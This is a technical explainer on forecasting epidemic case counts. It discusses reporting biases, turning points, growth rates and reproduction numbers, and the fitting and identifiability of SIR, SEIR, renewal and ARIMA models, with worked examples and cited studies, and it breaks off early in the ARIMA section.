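# Forecasting epidemic case counts with SIR, ARIMA and growth-curve models: accuracy near turning points

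## Case counts, waves and turning points

Epidemic forecasting estimates how many people an infectious disease will affect in the coming days, weeks or months. One common target is the number of new cases that health authorities will report over the next few weeks. Forecasters usually use one of three kinds of model. Compartment models, of which SIR (susceptible, infectious, recovered) is the simplest, simulate the spread of infection through a population. Time-series models, of which ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) is the standard one, predict a series from its own past values. Growth-curve models fit a fixed mathematical shape to the counts. One claim is that the choice between them matters most when a wave is just starting. Testing that claim first requires defining "case", "wave" and "inflection point", because people use these terms in different ways.

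### What a case count counts

An infection usually becomes a reported case only after the person develops symptoms, seeks a test, gets one and tests positive, and a laboratory or doctor reports the result to a health department. *Estimating the Under-ascertainment of COVID-19 cases in Toronto, Ontario* represents these steps as a pyramid, since people drop out at each one. It estimates the losses separately for three periods of spring 2020 because Ontario kept changing its rules on who could be tested. Most infected people without symptoms are never tested, and their number is uncertain. *Reconstructing the early global dynamics of under-ascertained COVID-19 cases and infections* assumes that half of all infections cause no symptoms, but allows for a range of 10 to 70%.

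Antibody surveys give an idea of how many infections case counts miss. In *Global SARS-CoV-2 seroprevalence from January 2020 to April 2022*, Bergeri, Whelan and colleagues (2022) compared the share of people with antibodies from infection to the share recorded as cases. In the third quarter of 2021, the ratio was around 2 to 1 in the high-income countries of Europe and the Americas, and over 100 to 1 in the low- and middle-income countries of Africa.

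Underreporting harms forecasts mainly when the share of infections reported changes, which can happen overnight. If a health department consistently finds one infection in ten, its counts are ten times too low but still rise and fall at the right rate. Wakabayashi, Matsumoto and colleagues (2026), in *Longitudinal characterization of COVID-19 across a surveillance transition in Japan*, followed thirteen waves between 2020 and 2025. Japanese doctors had to report every diagnosed case until September 2022. After that they reported only patients who were older, pregnant or at risk of serious illness, and from May 2023 the country relied on weekly counts from about 5,000 selected medical institutions. The official count for the wave of October 2022 to March 2023 is 12.0 million cases, but the paper estimates 19.2 million after adjusting for the missing mild cases. If a model were fitted to the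 official counts across September 2022 without such an adjustment, the effect of the new rule would be mistaken for a fall in transmission.

Case counts also arrive late, and authorities sometimes revise them. In *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) evaluated forecasts that used the date of report rather than the date of infection or onset of illness. In their data, 17% of state-weeks had at least one day whose count was later revised. Florida's count for one week in November 2021 was zero.

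For some diseases, authorities do not try to count every case. By mid-November 2026, the United States was more than two months into an unusually early flu season. Rivers (2026), in *Outbreak Outlook*, tracked it by the share of flu tests that came back positive (11.3%, up from 10.1% a week earlier) and the share of emergency visits due to flu (2.2%, up from 1.7%). Such percentages can show that a wave is growing, but forecasting them is different from forecasting case counts.

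### Incidence, running totals and the word "inflection"

Incidence is the number of new cases reported in a day or a week, and the cumulative count is the running total since the outbreak began. Each can be calculated from the other. For example, Lopez and colleagues calculated weekly incidence for the United States by subtracting each Saturday's cumulative count from the next Saturday's. Over a single wave, incidence rises and then falls, while the cumulative count rises in an S-shaped curve and levels off, so a reader who watches only the cumulative count can miss the peak in incidence.

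*Predicting the cumulative number of cases for the COVID-19 epidemic in China* (2020) lists the running total for the mainland day by day: 20,438 on 3 February, 24,324 on the 4th, 28,018 on the 5th, and up to 51,091 on the 15th. Subtracting each day's total from the next gives 3,886 new cases on 4 February, 3,694 on the 5th and 1,121 on the 15th. Incidence peaked on 4 February, but the peak appears on the cumulative curve only as the point where the line stops getting steeper.

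The slope of the cumulative case curve is the incidence, so incidence peaks at the curve's inflection point, where the slope stops increasing and starts to fall. *Early Outbreak of 2009 Influenza A (H1N1) in Mexico* defines the turning point of an outbreak this way.

The incidence curve has inflections of its own, so the word can be confusing. Suppose a health department reports 100, 200, 400 and then 800 cases in four successive weeks, so that the weekly increases are 100, 200 and 400. If the fifth count were 1,400, growth would have slowed from 100% to 75% a week, but the increase of 600 would still be the largest so far, so the curve would still be steepening. If the fifth count were 1,100, incidence would still be rising, but by 300 rather than the previous week's 400, so it would have passed its inflection. In a wave that slows gradually, the growth rate starts to fall first, then incidence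 inflects, and then incidence peaks. If cumulative cases follow a logistic curve, the simplest S shape, incidence inflects at two-thirds of its eventual peak.

Some papers use "inflection point" for different turning points. *Predication of Inflection Point and Outbreak Size of COVID-19 in New Epicentres* (2020) fits S-shaped curves to China's cumulative counts and gets an inflection on 8, 9 or 10 February, depending on how it transforms the counts beforehand. *The Framework for the Prediction of the Critical Turning Period* (2020) puts the inflection point of the same epidemic at about 18 February, because it uses the term for the peak of *existing* cases, the number of people ill at the time. That number keeps rising as long as new cases outnumber recoveries and deaths, so it peaks after incidence does. A statement that an epidemic has passed its inflection point is therefore ambiguous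 unless the speaker specifies the curve.

"Turning point" is the safer term for a time when incidence changes direction, whether at the start of a wave, its peak or the trough after it. *On Temporal Patterns and Circulation of Influenza Virus Strains in Taiwan, 2008-2014* distinguishes the turning point at the peak from the one where the next wave begins.

### Growth rate, doubling time and reproduction number

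The growth rate $r$ is the slope of the logarithm of incidence. Between two counts $I_1$ and $I_2$ taken $\Delta t$ days apart it is

$$r = \frac{\ln(I_2/I_1)}{\Delta t}.$$

The doubling time is $\ln 2 / r$. For the small outbreak above, it is seven days, so $r = \ln 2 / 7 \approx 0.099$ per day, or growth of about 10% a day. When incidence falls, $r$ is negative.

The reproduction number $R$ is the average number of people whom one case infects. It is above 1 exactly when the growth rate is above zero, so either one distinguishes growth from decline. But $R$ alone does not determine how fast infections grow. As Parag, Thompson and Donnelly (2022) explain in *Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?*, $R = 2$ means that infections roughly double with each generation of cases, whether a generation takes three days or three weeks.

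To convert the growth rate $r$ into the reproduction number $R$, a forecaster needs the generation time $T$, which is the average interval between one person's infection and the infections that person causes, and an assumption about how much that interval varies. In a simple SIR model, $R = 1 + rT$. If every interval has the same length, the formula is $R = e^{rT}$, which *Scenario-driven shifts in future Usutu and West Nile virus outbreak characteristics* uses for two mosquito-borne viruses. With a generation time of five days, the weekly counts 100, 200, 400, 800 give an $R$ of 1.5 by the SIR formula and 1.6 by the second. With ten days, they give 2.0 and 2.7, and the counts alone can't determine which value is right.

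*Challenges in control of COVID-19* argues that reproduction numbers dominate public discussion without good reason, since anyone can see from the data whether cases are growing more slowly. This criticism is largely fair for forecasts a few weeks ahead, but $R$ also indicates how much transmission people must prevent, which the growth rate alone does not. At $R = 2$, an epidemic starts to shrink only once people prevent more than half of all transmissions. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) uses $R$ to report COVID-19 trends for the country and its states in *Current Epidemic Trends (Based on Rt)* (2024). Growth rates also depend on assumptions. Real counts are noisy, so analysts have to smooth them before calculating a slope, and Parag and colleagues show that the choice of smoothing can amount to an assumption about transmission.

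Errors in the case counts carry over into both numbers. Suppose the health department in the example had been expanding its testing, and detected 10% of infections in week 1 but 20% in week 4. Infections would then have risen fourfold, from 1,000 to 4,000, while reported cases rose eightfold, and the true doubling time would be ten and a half days. Also, if reports trail infections by a week and infections are still doubling weekly, twice as many people are catching the disease now as the latest count reflects.

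### Phases of a wave

An epidemic wave has no agreed definition. Harvey, Chan and colleagues (*Epidemiological waves*, 2023) wrote an algorithm to find waves in national COVID-19 data. They had to choose how long a rise must last (35 days) and how far cases must fall before the next rise is a new wave (61% of the peak). With those settings, the algorithm merges the first two US waves, which most people would see as separate.

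For judging forecasts the more useful division is into phases. Lopez and colleagues sorted every week in every US state into one of four, using estimates of $R$:

- *increasing*: a probability of at least 90% that $R$ is above 1;
- *decreasing*: the same probability that $R$ is below 1;
- *peak*: the weeks between an increasing and a decreasing phase;
- *nadir*: the weeks between a decreasing and an increasing phase.

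A week that is hard to classify belongs to the increasing phase if it falls between two increasing stretches. The peak here is a stretch of weeks during which $R$ is close to 1, not a single highest count.

A week's label depends partly on what comes after it, so in an uncertain week nobody can yet know whether cases have peaked or growth has only paused. The same is true of the start of a wave, which Wakabayashi and colleagues date to the first week of a *sustained* increase after a low point. CDC's *Weekly US Influenza Surveillance Report* (2026) found flu activity still increasing nationally in the week ending 21 November, but it was not yet clear how many more weeks of increase would follow.

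### What makes a wave turn

Infections grow exponentially while nearly everyone is still susceptible and nothing else changes. *Estimation of reproduction numbers in real time* states that this growth lasts for as long as one can ignore the depletion of susceptible people.

That depletion is the textbook reason for a peak. Infectious people meet more and more others who have already had the disease, and $R$ drifts down. Write $R_0$ for the reproduction number at the outset, when nobody is immune. In a plain SIR model, or in SEIR, which adds a state for people exposed but not yet infectious, the number of infectious people peaks when the susceptible share of the population has fallen to $1/R_0$. For $R_0 = 3$ this means that two-thirds of the population have already caught the disease. (New infections in the SIR model crest slightly earlier.)

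Many real waves turn long before immunity alone would stop their growth, because people change their behaviour. Weitz, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Awareness-driven behavior changes can shift the shape of epidemics away from peaks*, simulated a population of ten million with $R_0 = 3$ in which people cut their contacts as daily deaths rose. Infections peaked while most people were still susceptible, then declined very slowly because people relaxed whenever deaths fell. In most of the 17 US states that Weitz and colleagues examined, people began to move around more *before* deaths peaked, which the simple version of the model rules out. To reproduce this pattern, they had to add fatigue and lasting precautions such as masks. It is therefore hard to specify in advance how behaviour will turn a wave. Government rules also work by changing behaviour, but the date of the change is at least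 public.

Seasons can also contribute to waves by changing how well a virus spreads and how people mix. A new variant can make cases rise again in a population that had them under control. In Japan, the weekly peak rose from 120 cases per 100,000 people in the fifth wave, when Delta was dominant, to 440 in the sixth, when Omicron was, although Wakabayashi and colleagues decline to attribute the difference to any one cause. Immunity also wanes, which makes people susceptible again, and *Persistence of the Omicron variant of SARS-CoV-2 in Australia* gives this as one reason waves recur.

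Finally, reported case counts can turn even when the spread of the virus changes little. Harvey and colleagues contrast Italy's wave of spring 2020 with the one that began that autumn, when there were far more reported cases per death. They attribute much of the second wave's height to wider testing, and say that the size of the actual wave is impossible to determine without strong assumptions. Combining regional counts also affects the curve's shape. The outbreak in the United States moved from one part of the country to another, so the national curve shows overlapping local waves.

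The loss of susceptible people is the only one of these causes that a plain SIR model produces by itself. A forecaster must add the others by hand, for instance by changing the transmission rate on a chosen date. Only three of the 26 models in the evaluation by Lopez and colleagues assumed that social distancing and similar behaviour would change during the forecast period.

### Three assumptions about what continues

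Every forecast assumes that something about the past will carry on, and the three families differ in what that something is.

A forecaster using a compartment model assumes that the *transmission process* continues, with people infecting each other and recovering at the rates estimated so far. The forecast curve bends only as the number of susceptible people falls. Compartment models are mechanistic, meaning that they build on how infection spreads. Renewal-equation models are also mechanistic. They predict new infections from past ones, weighted by how infectious people are at each stage and multiplied by $R$.

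A forecaster using ARIMA assumes that each week's count will keep the same statistical relation to the counts of earlier weeks. The model does not represent people or the virus. Adiga, Dubhashi and colleagues (2020), in *Mathematical Models for COVID-19 Pandemic*, note that such methods are fast but depend crucially on past data, and that they usually perform poorly when people adapt their behaviour.

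A forecaster using a growth curve assumes that the cumulative count will follow an S-shaped curve of a known type, and that the data so far show which part of the curve the outbreak has reached. Kriston (2020), in *Predictive accuracy of a hierarchical logistic model of cumulative SARS-CoV-2 case growth*, calls such models phenomenological because they fit a function to the data without clear assumptions about the underlying process. Kriston also points out that his own curve describes reported cases, which include testing biases, rather than true cases.

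The boundaries between the three model families are not strict. *Adaptive COVID-19 Trajectory Forecasting Using MAB-Inspired Ensemble Weighting* (Karami, Redondo Anton and colleagues, 2026) compares ten models from the three families, and lists plain exponential growth with the time-series models in one place and with the growth curves in another. Both classifications are reasonable.

The health department that reported 100, 200, 400 and 800 cases in successive weeks can use any of the three models to forecast how many it will report in week 8. It knows that cases have doubled every week and total 1,500, but not what share of infections it is finding, how many people remain susceptible, or whether anyone has begun to stay at home.

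## Fitting a compartment model

To forecast week 8 with a compartment model, the health department has to estimate how fast people infect one another and how fast they recover, then simulate the epidemic at those rates. Four weeks of doubling case counts constrain the difference between the two rates fairly well but barely constrain either rate on its own. The peak depends on both rates, the reporting rate, and the number of people at risk.

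### The SIR and SEIR equations

The SIR model divides a population of $N$ people into $S$ susceptible, $I$ infectious and $R$ recovered. (The compartment $R$ is not the reproduction number, which below always carries a subscript.) People move between the compartments at these rates:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\beta I \frac{S}{N}, \quad \frac{dI}{dt} = \beta I \frac{S}{N} - \gamma I, \quad \frac{dR}{dt} = \gamma I.$$

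Karami and colleagues also keep a running total $C$ of reported cases, which grows by $\rho \beta S I/N$ a day.

The transmission rate $\beta$ is the number of people an infectious person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible. Only a share $S/N$ of people are susceptible, so $I$ infectious people cause $\beta S I/N$ new infections per day. The recovery rate $\gamma$ is one divided by the average infectious period, and the reporting rate $\rho$ is the share of infections that appear in the case counts.

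Early in an outbreak $S/N$ is close to 1, so $dI/dt \approx (\beta - \gamma) I$ and infections grow exponentially at rate $r = \beta - \gamma$. An infectious person infects $\beta$ people a day for $1/\gamma$ days on average, so $R_0 = \beta/\gamma$.

Setting $dI/dt = 0$ gives the condition mentioned earlier for the peak in infectious people, $S/N = \gamma/\beta = 1/R_0$. To find the height of that peak, write $s$ and $i$ for the susceptible and infectious shares of the population and divide the second equation by the first:

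$$\frac{di}{ds} = -1 + \frac{1}{R_0 s}.$$

Starting from $s \approx 1$ and $i \approx 0$, this integrates to $i = 1 - s + \ln(s)/R_0$. Substituting $s = 1/R_0$ gives the peak prevalence, the largest share of the population infectious at one time:

$$i_{\max} = 1 - \frac{1 + \ln R_0}{R_0}.$$

Health departments report new cases, not prevalence, and new infections peak when $s$ is still $1/R_0 + i$. *Mapping Incidence and Prevalence Peak Data for SIR Forecasting Applications* (Murph, Gibson and colleagues, 2024) points out that an earlier SIR method for forecasting influenza peaks treated incidence as prevalence, because the convenient formulas existed only for prevalence. It shows that this biases the estimated rates, and derives the corresponding calculation for incidence.

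In the SEIR model, people in the exposed compartment $E$ become infectious at rate $\kappa$, so $1/\kappa$ is the average latent period:

$$\frac{dE}{dt} = \frac{\beta S I}{N} - \kappa E, \quad \frac{dI}{dt} = \kappa E - \gamma I.$$

The equations for $S$ and $R$ stay the same. Karami and colleagues count a case when the person becomes infectious, so $dC/dt = \rho\kappa E$. $R_0$ is still $\beta/\gamma$, but the latent period slows each generation down, and the same growth rate therefore implies a higher $R_0$:

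$$R_0 = \left(1 + \frac{r}{\kappa}\right)\left(1 + \frac{r}{\gamma}\right).$$

For weekly doubling and a five-day infectious period, adding a three-day latent period raises $R_0$ from 1.5 to 1.9.

### From counts to a forecast

The forecaster first chooses a population and decides how many people are in each compartment on the first day. Karami and colleagues assume that everyone is susceptible except a small number of people already infected. That is reasonable for a new virus, but for a later wave the initial susceptible share is unknown.

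Case counts cannot determine every rate in the model, so modellers commonly take some rates from the literature and fit the others. The recovery rate is a good one to take from the literature because it depends mainly on the pathogen, while the transmission rate also depends on how people behave. In a Bayesian fit, the forecaster can give each rate a prior, a distribution of plausible values, instead of a single value. Priors can also describe the epidemic curve. Murph and colleagues build theirs from the height and timing of past peaks, which discourages fits that match the first few weeks well but then project an implausibly high peak.

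A computer searches for the sets of parameters that best match the reported counts. For each trial set, it solves the equations and compares the weekly differences of $C$ with those counts. The quality of a match depends on how much noise the forecaster expects in the counts, so the forecaster must also choose a noise distribution, typically a Poisson or the wider negative binomial.

The last step is to simulate forward many times to get a prediction interval. Karami and colleagues make many noisy copies of the observed series, refit the model to each, and take the middle 95% of the resulting trajectories as the interval. A Bayesian forecaster draws parameter sets from the fitted distribution and runs each one forward. Both methods cover uncertainty about the parameters and the counts, assuming the model is correct. If the model has a constant $\beta$ and people start staying at home next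 week, the interval doesn't account for that change.

### Equal growth, unequal epidemics

A parameter is identifiable if the available data can determine its value. The department's counts imply that $\beta - \gamma$ is about 0.1 a day, but any pair of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ with that difference remains possible. The table compares three of these pairs in a city of one million people that detects one infection in ten and reports it immediately. The case counts are approximate.

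| $\beta$, $\gamma$ (per day) | Infectious period | $R_0$ | Infectious at the peak | Reported in week 8 | Reported in the peak week | Ever infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.2 | 5 days | 1.5 | 6% | 7,000 | 9,000 | 58% |
| 0.2, 0.1 | 10 days | 2 | 15% | 8,100 | 12,000 | 80% |
| 0.15, 0.05 | 20 days | 3 | 30% | 8,700 | 14,000 | 94% |

Peak prevalence differs almost fivefold between the top and bottom rows, but much of that gap arises because people in the bottom row stay infectious four times as long. The peak in *reported weekly cases* differs by a factor of only about 1.6, and all three epidemics peak around week 10. Confusing these pairs is therefore a moderate problem for forecasting case counts, but a serious one for deciding how strict control measures should be. Stopping growth means preventing a third of transmissions if $R_0$ is 1.5 and two-thirds if it is 3.

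The reporting rate $\rho$ matters more. In the SIR equations, $\rho$ and the population $N$ affect the reported counts only through their product. A city of a million that reports one infection in ten produces the same curve as one with 200,000 people at risk that reports one in two, provided the same shares of the population are infectious and susceptible at the start. If the city of a million reports half of its infections instead of a tenth, all three pairs give between 11,000 and 12,500 cases in week 8, not far below the 12,800 that plain doubling would give. The peak is five times as high as in the table and comes about 16 days later. The first four counts would barely differ, because very few people have lost their susceptibility by then in either case.

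*A modified Susceptible-Infected-Recovered model for observed under-reported incidence data* (2020) shows that early case counts carry no information about the share of infections that gets reported, because reported cases grow at rate $\beta - \gamma$ whatever that share is while nearly everyone is susceptible. The share can be estimated as the outbreak matures and growth slows. Mielke and Christiansen (2023) are more pessimistic in *Fundamental Lack of Information in Observed Disease and Hospitalization Data*, concluding that a constant level of underreporting can stay hidden in the disease dynamics and that finding it takes antibody surveys or large random samples.

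To estimate the reporting and transmission rates from case counts, a forecaster needs to know how many people were susceptible at the start. Campillo-Funollet and Van Yperen (2026) show in *Comprehensive identifiability analysis and reliable parameter estimation for an SEIR model* that the observed series stays the same if the reporting rate is multiplied by any constant, every compartment is divided by that constant, and the transmission rate is adjusted to match. Knowing the size of the susceptible population rules out these alternatives, but collecting a longer series does not.

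Some modellers estimate an *effective population size*, which excludes any people in a city whom the outbreak cannot reach. *A linear noise approximation for stochastic epidemic models* (2020) reports that, without prior information, it is difficult to estimate this quantity together with the probability of detecting a case. The census gives an upper limit and the size of the outbreak so far gives a lower one, but before a peak these limits can be very far apart.

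SEIR has a further ambiguity because swapping $\kappa$ and $\gamma$ does not change $R_0$ in the formula above. Campillo-Funollet and Van Yperen show that the swap can also leave the whole prevalence curve unchanged if the initial numbers of susceptible and exposed people are adjusted to compensate. They simulated an epidemic with $\kappa = 0.3$ and $\gamma = 0.1$ and ran a standard fitting routine from a million starting guesses. About 80% of the guesses led to the swapped values, including many that began close to the true ones. The swapped solution requires a susceptible population 2.1 times the size of the actual population, so a careful forecaster would reject it. If the reporting rate is unknown, though, the compartments can shrink to a plausible size, and the forecaster can no longer reject the solution on those grounds. In noise-free data, the current reproduction number is identifiable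 despite both ambiguities, even when the reporting rate and the number of susceptible people are not.

### What the data reveal before the peak

All of these ambiguities exist even with perfect data, and noise adds another. In the plain SIR model, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ have a unique solution if the counts are perfect and the reporting rate is known. Melikechi, Young and colleagues (2021) examined the effect of noise on this model in *Limits of epidemic prediction using SIR models*. They simulated an epidemic in a population of ten million with $\beta = 0.21$ and $\gamma = 0.07$, so that $R_0$ was 3. They then added noise to the daily counts and refitted the model to 1,000 noisy versions, using data up to the peak of infections, around day 120. The estimates of $R_0$ ranged from 1.88 to 5.01. Plotted against each other, the estimates of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ lay close to a line of slope 1, which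 means the fits determined the difference $\beta - \gamma$ well but not the two values separately.

$R_0$ is harder to estimate earlier in the same epidemic. Suppose that on day 60 testing catches every infection and the noise is 20% of new cases. By their formula, a statistical test would still have an even chance of failing to distinguish the true $R_0$ of 3 from an $R_0$ of about 6.7. Using the larger value would underestimate the length of the epidemic by more than 20%.

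Melikechi and colleagues also fitted New York City's daily cases from 29 February to 14 March 2020 under different assumed reporting rates. The best-fitting $R_0$ rose from 1.03 at a reporting rate of 1% to 3.58 at 25%, while the growth rate stayed between 0.59 and 0.66 a day. Some of these fits are clearly implausible. The one at 1%, for example, implies that people were infectious for little more than an hour. This is a good reason to take $\gamma$ from clinical or contact-tracing studies, as Melikechi and colleagues recommend.

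Their main approximation is accurate for about the first 80% of the time to the peak. This figure is easy to misread as the date from which the peak becomes predictable, but they do not identify such a date.

*Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time* (Case, Young and Hébert-Dufresne, 2023) measured how much more probable the true value of each quantity becomes as daily data accumulate, in a simulated SIR outbreak where the initial susceptible share was also unknown. During exponential growth, the fit quickly identified the growth rate. The height and timing of the peak became clearer as infections began to saturate, and by the time the outbreak peaked, their true values were on average more than 20 times as probable as before any data. $R_0$ and the final size of the outbreak stayed poorly determined until well into the decline, when the recovery rate could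 be estimated from the falling curve.

So an SIR fit can get close to the right peak without the right $R_0$, just as the three pairs in the table all peak around week 10. But much of the information about the peak arrives when the curve is already bending. Testing more often, which raised the number of observations from 10 to 40, helped little when all of them fell before the peak. Small, slow outbreaks were even harder to forecast. Case and colleagues also assumed a known and constant testing rate, which made the task easier.

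### Spain in March 2020

In a real epidemic, the case curve may bend for reasons unrelated to the loss of susceptible people. In *Predictability*, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) asked whether the peak of Spain's first COVID-19 wave could have been forecast while cases were still rising, and answered "No, they can't" at the start of their abstract.

They added a confined compartment to SIR. Susceptible people enter confinement at rate $q$ and leave it at rate $p$, either because they have essential jobs or because they stop complying. Deaths and recoveries both remove people from the infectious compartment, at a combined rate $\lambda$. The model assumes that infections remain a small share of the population, so only confinement can turn the curve. In the long run a share $p/(p+q)$ of people stays in circulation, and the epidemic shrinks only if

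$$R_0 \,\frac{p}{p+q} < 1.$$

On the wrong side of this threshold, confinement slows growth for a while and exponential growth then resumes at a lower rate. The trouble for a forecaster is that the curve bends in both cases. On the right side of the threshold, the number of days from the start of confinement to the peak is

$$t_{\max} = \frac{1}{p+q}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{\beta q}{\lambda(p+q) - \beta p}\right).$$

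Near the threshold, the denominator approaches zero and the peak moves later without limit. With $\beta = 0.425$, $q = 0.062$ and $\lambda = 0.021$ a day, which Castro and colleagues obtained from the Spanish fit, the peak comes after 54 days if 0.1% of confined people return to circulation each day, after 87 days if 0.3% do, and never if 0.35% do.

Castro and colleagues fitted the model to Spain's official counts of active cases, daily recoveries and daily deaths up to 29 March. They dated confinement from the closure of schools and universities on 11 March, three days before the strict lockdown. Their priors ranged from 0 to 1 a day for $\beta$ and $\lambda$, and from 0 to 5 for $p$ and $q$. The model fitted past data well, but its 95% interval ranged from a flattening epidemic to continued exponential growth. The measures produced a peak in only 26% of the fitted parameter sets and merely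 slowed the spread in the rest.

Active cases peaked around 18 April. This doesn't show that the 26% was wrong, because the forecast was conditional on the measures in force. On 30 March, the day after the last data point, Spain closed all businesses that did not provide key services, which Castro and colleagues think may have played an important role. The priors on $p$ and $q$ were also very wide, and they suggest that mobile-phone location data could help to estimate how many people were staying in. They call the fitted rates "effective" parameters, meaning that the values include the effects of whatever the model leaves out. The rates therefore don't describe the virus itself. A $\lambda$ of 0.021 means that a person remains an active case for 48 days, and together with $\beta$ it implies an $R_0$ of about 20.

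To check whether poor data were to blame, they generated a complete, noise-free series from the model and fitted only the growing phase. The possible trajectories still diverged widely, and adding more days of data did not always narrow the range. The fit did rather well at predicting whether the epidemic would peak, but less well at predicting the size and date of later events. The parameters used to generate the series lay on the uncontrolled side of the threshold, and the fit gave only a 3% chance that the epidemic was under control.

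Forecasts remained uncertain even after the peak. Fits to the Spanish data up to 18 April and up to 9 May appeared to have narrower intervals, but the counts departed from the most likely forecast after about two weeks. Estimates of the date when active cases would fall below 1,000 spanned about three months.

### Letting transmission vary

The usual fix is to let the transmission rate, $\beta$, change over time. A forecaster can give $\beta$ a new value on the date of a lockdown, or let it vary slightly from week to week. The model can then fit almost any past curve, including waves that turn because people change their behaviour, but the forecaster also has to assume how $\beta$ will change in the future.

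Many forecasters drop the compartments and work with the renewal equation. If $J_t$ is the number of new infections on day $t$, then

$$J_t = R_t \sum_{k \geq 1} w_k\, J_{t-k},$$

where $w_k$ is the share of a person's onward infections that happen $k$ days after that person's own. $R_t$ is the reproduction number on day $t$. There is no need to specify a population or a susceptible share, which gets rid of some of the worst identifiability problems. The assumptions about illness remain, though. *On the Equivalence of Instantaneous and Mechanistic Reproduction Numbers* (2026) shows that the weights $w_k$ themselves encode a latent and an infectious period, so anyone who picks a set of weights has implicitly chosen a compartment model.

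Banholzer, Mellan and colleagues (2023), in *A comparison of short-term probabilistic forecasts for the incidence of COVID-19*, describe two popular programs that work this way. EpiEstim estimates $R_t$ over a recent window; a longer window makes the estimate smoother but slower to react. EpiNow2 also models the delay from infection to report and the effects of weekdays. In the six US states they studied, such forecasts were on average no more accurate than those of statistical time-series models. Nash, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting COVID-19 cases in US states using reconstructed incidence data*, estimated $R_t$ from the last ten days and held it constant for a four-week forecast. Errors grew with each week ahead. They attribute this to changes in behaviour and restrictions, which make a constant $R_t$ less and less plausible.

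Near a peak, a forecast that holds $R_t$ constant tends to be too high. In the middle row of the table, where $R_0$ is 2, if the department makes a new forecast at the end of week 8, its last two counts are about 5,100 and 8,100, a rise of 58%. $R_t$ has already fallen from 2 to 1.6 and will keep falling, but holding it constant continues the recent growth and gives roughly 20,000 cases for week 10. The model epidemic peaks that week at about 12,000. An $R_t$ estimate that averages over past days or uses late reports is already out of date when the forecast starts, which makes the overshoot larger.

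*Emergence of the reproduction matrix in epidemic forecasting* also points out that any projection from a single reproduction number is essentially exponential extrapolation and gives no information about the height or date of the peak. Putting the finite population back into the renewal equation helps, but the forecasts in the paper's simulations still overshot the peak because they treated everyone in the population as alike.

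Differences between people matter most where a few have many more contacts than others. Green, Overton and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting of infectious disease epidemics in sexual networks using attenuated renewal processes*, tested this on the 2022 mpox outbreaks among men who have sex with men in London, New York, San Francisco, Madrid and Barcelona. The best-connected men tend to be infected first, so $R_t$ drops long before the population runs short of susceptible people. One of their models, a renewal model with ordinary susceptible depletion, let $R_t$ follow a random walk, equally likely to drift up or down. It forecast too many cases in every city, mainly before the peak. For the fourth week ahead in New York, its average error score was 1,220 cases, compared with 303 for a random walk on the case counts alone. In simulated networks where everyone had the same number of partners,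 the renewal model performed best of the five models compared.

Green and colleagues then let $R_t$ decline. The version in which it fell along an S-shaped curve over time cut the New York score to 180 and had the lowest average error, measured in cases, in all five cities. A version that tied the decline to the share of people already infected did well in simulations but overshot in most of the real outbreaks, because early counts were too erratic to estimate the rate of decline. Green and colleagues caution that vaccination and changes in behaviour could explain the falling $R_t$ as well as the network does.

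In simulations that imitated real sexual networks, however, the built-in decline tended to make both of these versions forecast too few cases early on, when there was little data and the prior pulled $R_t$ down too soon. *Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation* (2025) proposes a more general method, "epimodulation", which multiplies any model's forecast by a factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks as infections accumulate. This guarantees that the forecast will eventually peak, but the peak may come after the forecast period or in the wrong week.

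Some forecasters have correctly predicted a turning point using information beyond the case counts. *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* describes Poland's third wave, which peaked in the week ending 3 April 2021. Most models overshot, and the combined forecast showed a sustained increase. Two Polish teams that simulated individual people predicted the downturn. They later explained that they had expected the government to tighten restrictions, as it did on 27 March, and had allowed for a possible seasonal effect.

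## Fitting an ARIMA model

An ARIMA model has no transmission rate, population or reporting rate to estimate, so it avoids the identifiability problems of compartment models. The health department needs only its past counts. But the model doesn't represent people becoming immune or staying at home, so it has no mechanism that ends a wave. The forecast also depends heavily on how the department prepares the counts before fitting. From weekly counts of 100, 200, 400 and 800 cases, ARIMA and closely related models can give anything from 800 to 12,800 cases for week 8.

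### Autoregression, differencing and moving averages

An *autoregressive* model predicts each value of a series from the values just before it. With one such term,

$$y_t = c + \phi\, y_{t-1} + e_t,$$

where $c$ is a constant, $\phi$ is a coefficient that the forecaster estimates, and $e_t$ is the error, the part of $y_t$ that the past does not predict. If $\phi$ is between −1 and 1, the forecasts return to a fixed level, $c/(1-\phi)$, however high the last count was. This suits a *stationary* series, whose mean and variability stay the same over time. Case counts in a growing epidemic are not stationary.

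*Differencing* replaces each value with its change from the previous one. Weekly counts of 100, 200, 400 and 800 become 100, 200 and 400, which are still growing. The natural logarithms of the counts (4.61, 5.30, 5.99 and 6.68) rise by 0.69 each week, so one round of differencing on the log scale removes the trend. Each of those differences is a weekly growth rate. The word "integrated" in ARIMA refers to reversing this step by adding the changes the model predicts to the last value.

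A *moving-average* term uses past forecast errors. Suppose the forecast for week 4 was 700 and the count was 800, an error of 100. In a model with one difference and a moving-average coefficient of −0.4, the forecast for week 5 is 800 − 0.4 × 100 = 760, which treats 40 of the 100 unexpected cases as noise. These terms are unrelated to the seven-day averages that health departments plot.

Writing $y'_t$ for the series after differencing, the full model, as *Non-seasonal ARIMA models* sets it out, is

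$$y'_t = c + \sum_{i=1}^{p} \phi_i\, y'_{t-i} + \sum_{j=1}^{q} \theta_j\, e_{t-j} + e_t.$$

In an ARIMA($p,d,q$) model, $p$ is the number of autoregressive terms, $d$ is the number of times the forecaster differences the series, and $q$ is the number of past errors included. Karami and colleagues use ARIMA(1,1,0) because their shortest fitting windows are only ten days long. This model predicts each day's change in incidence from the previous day's change.

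The seasonal form, SARIMA, adds a second set of orders and a period $s$, and is written as ($p,d,q$)($P,D,Q$)$_s$. The second set works like the first, but at lags that are multiples of $s$. For daily counts with a weekday pattern, $s$ is 7, and for weekly counts with a yearly pattern, it is 52.

### Preparing the counts and choosing the orders

The usual procedure is to make the series stationary, study its autocorrelations, fit the model they suggest, and check the errors for any remaining pattern (Nau, *Slides on ARIMA models*).

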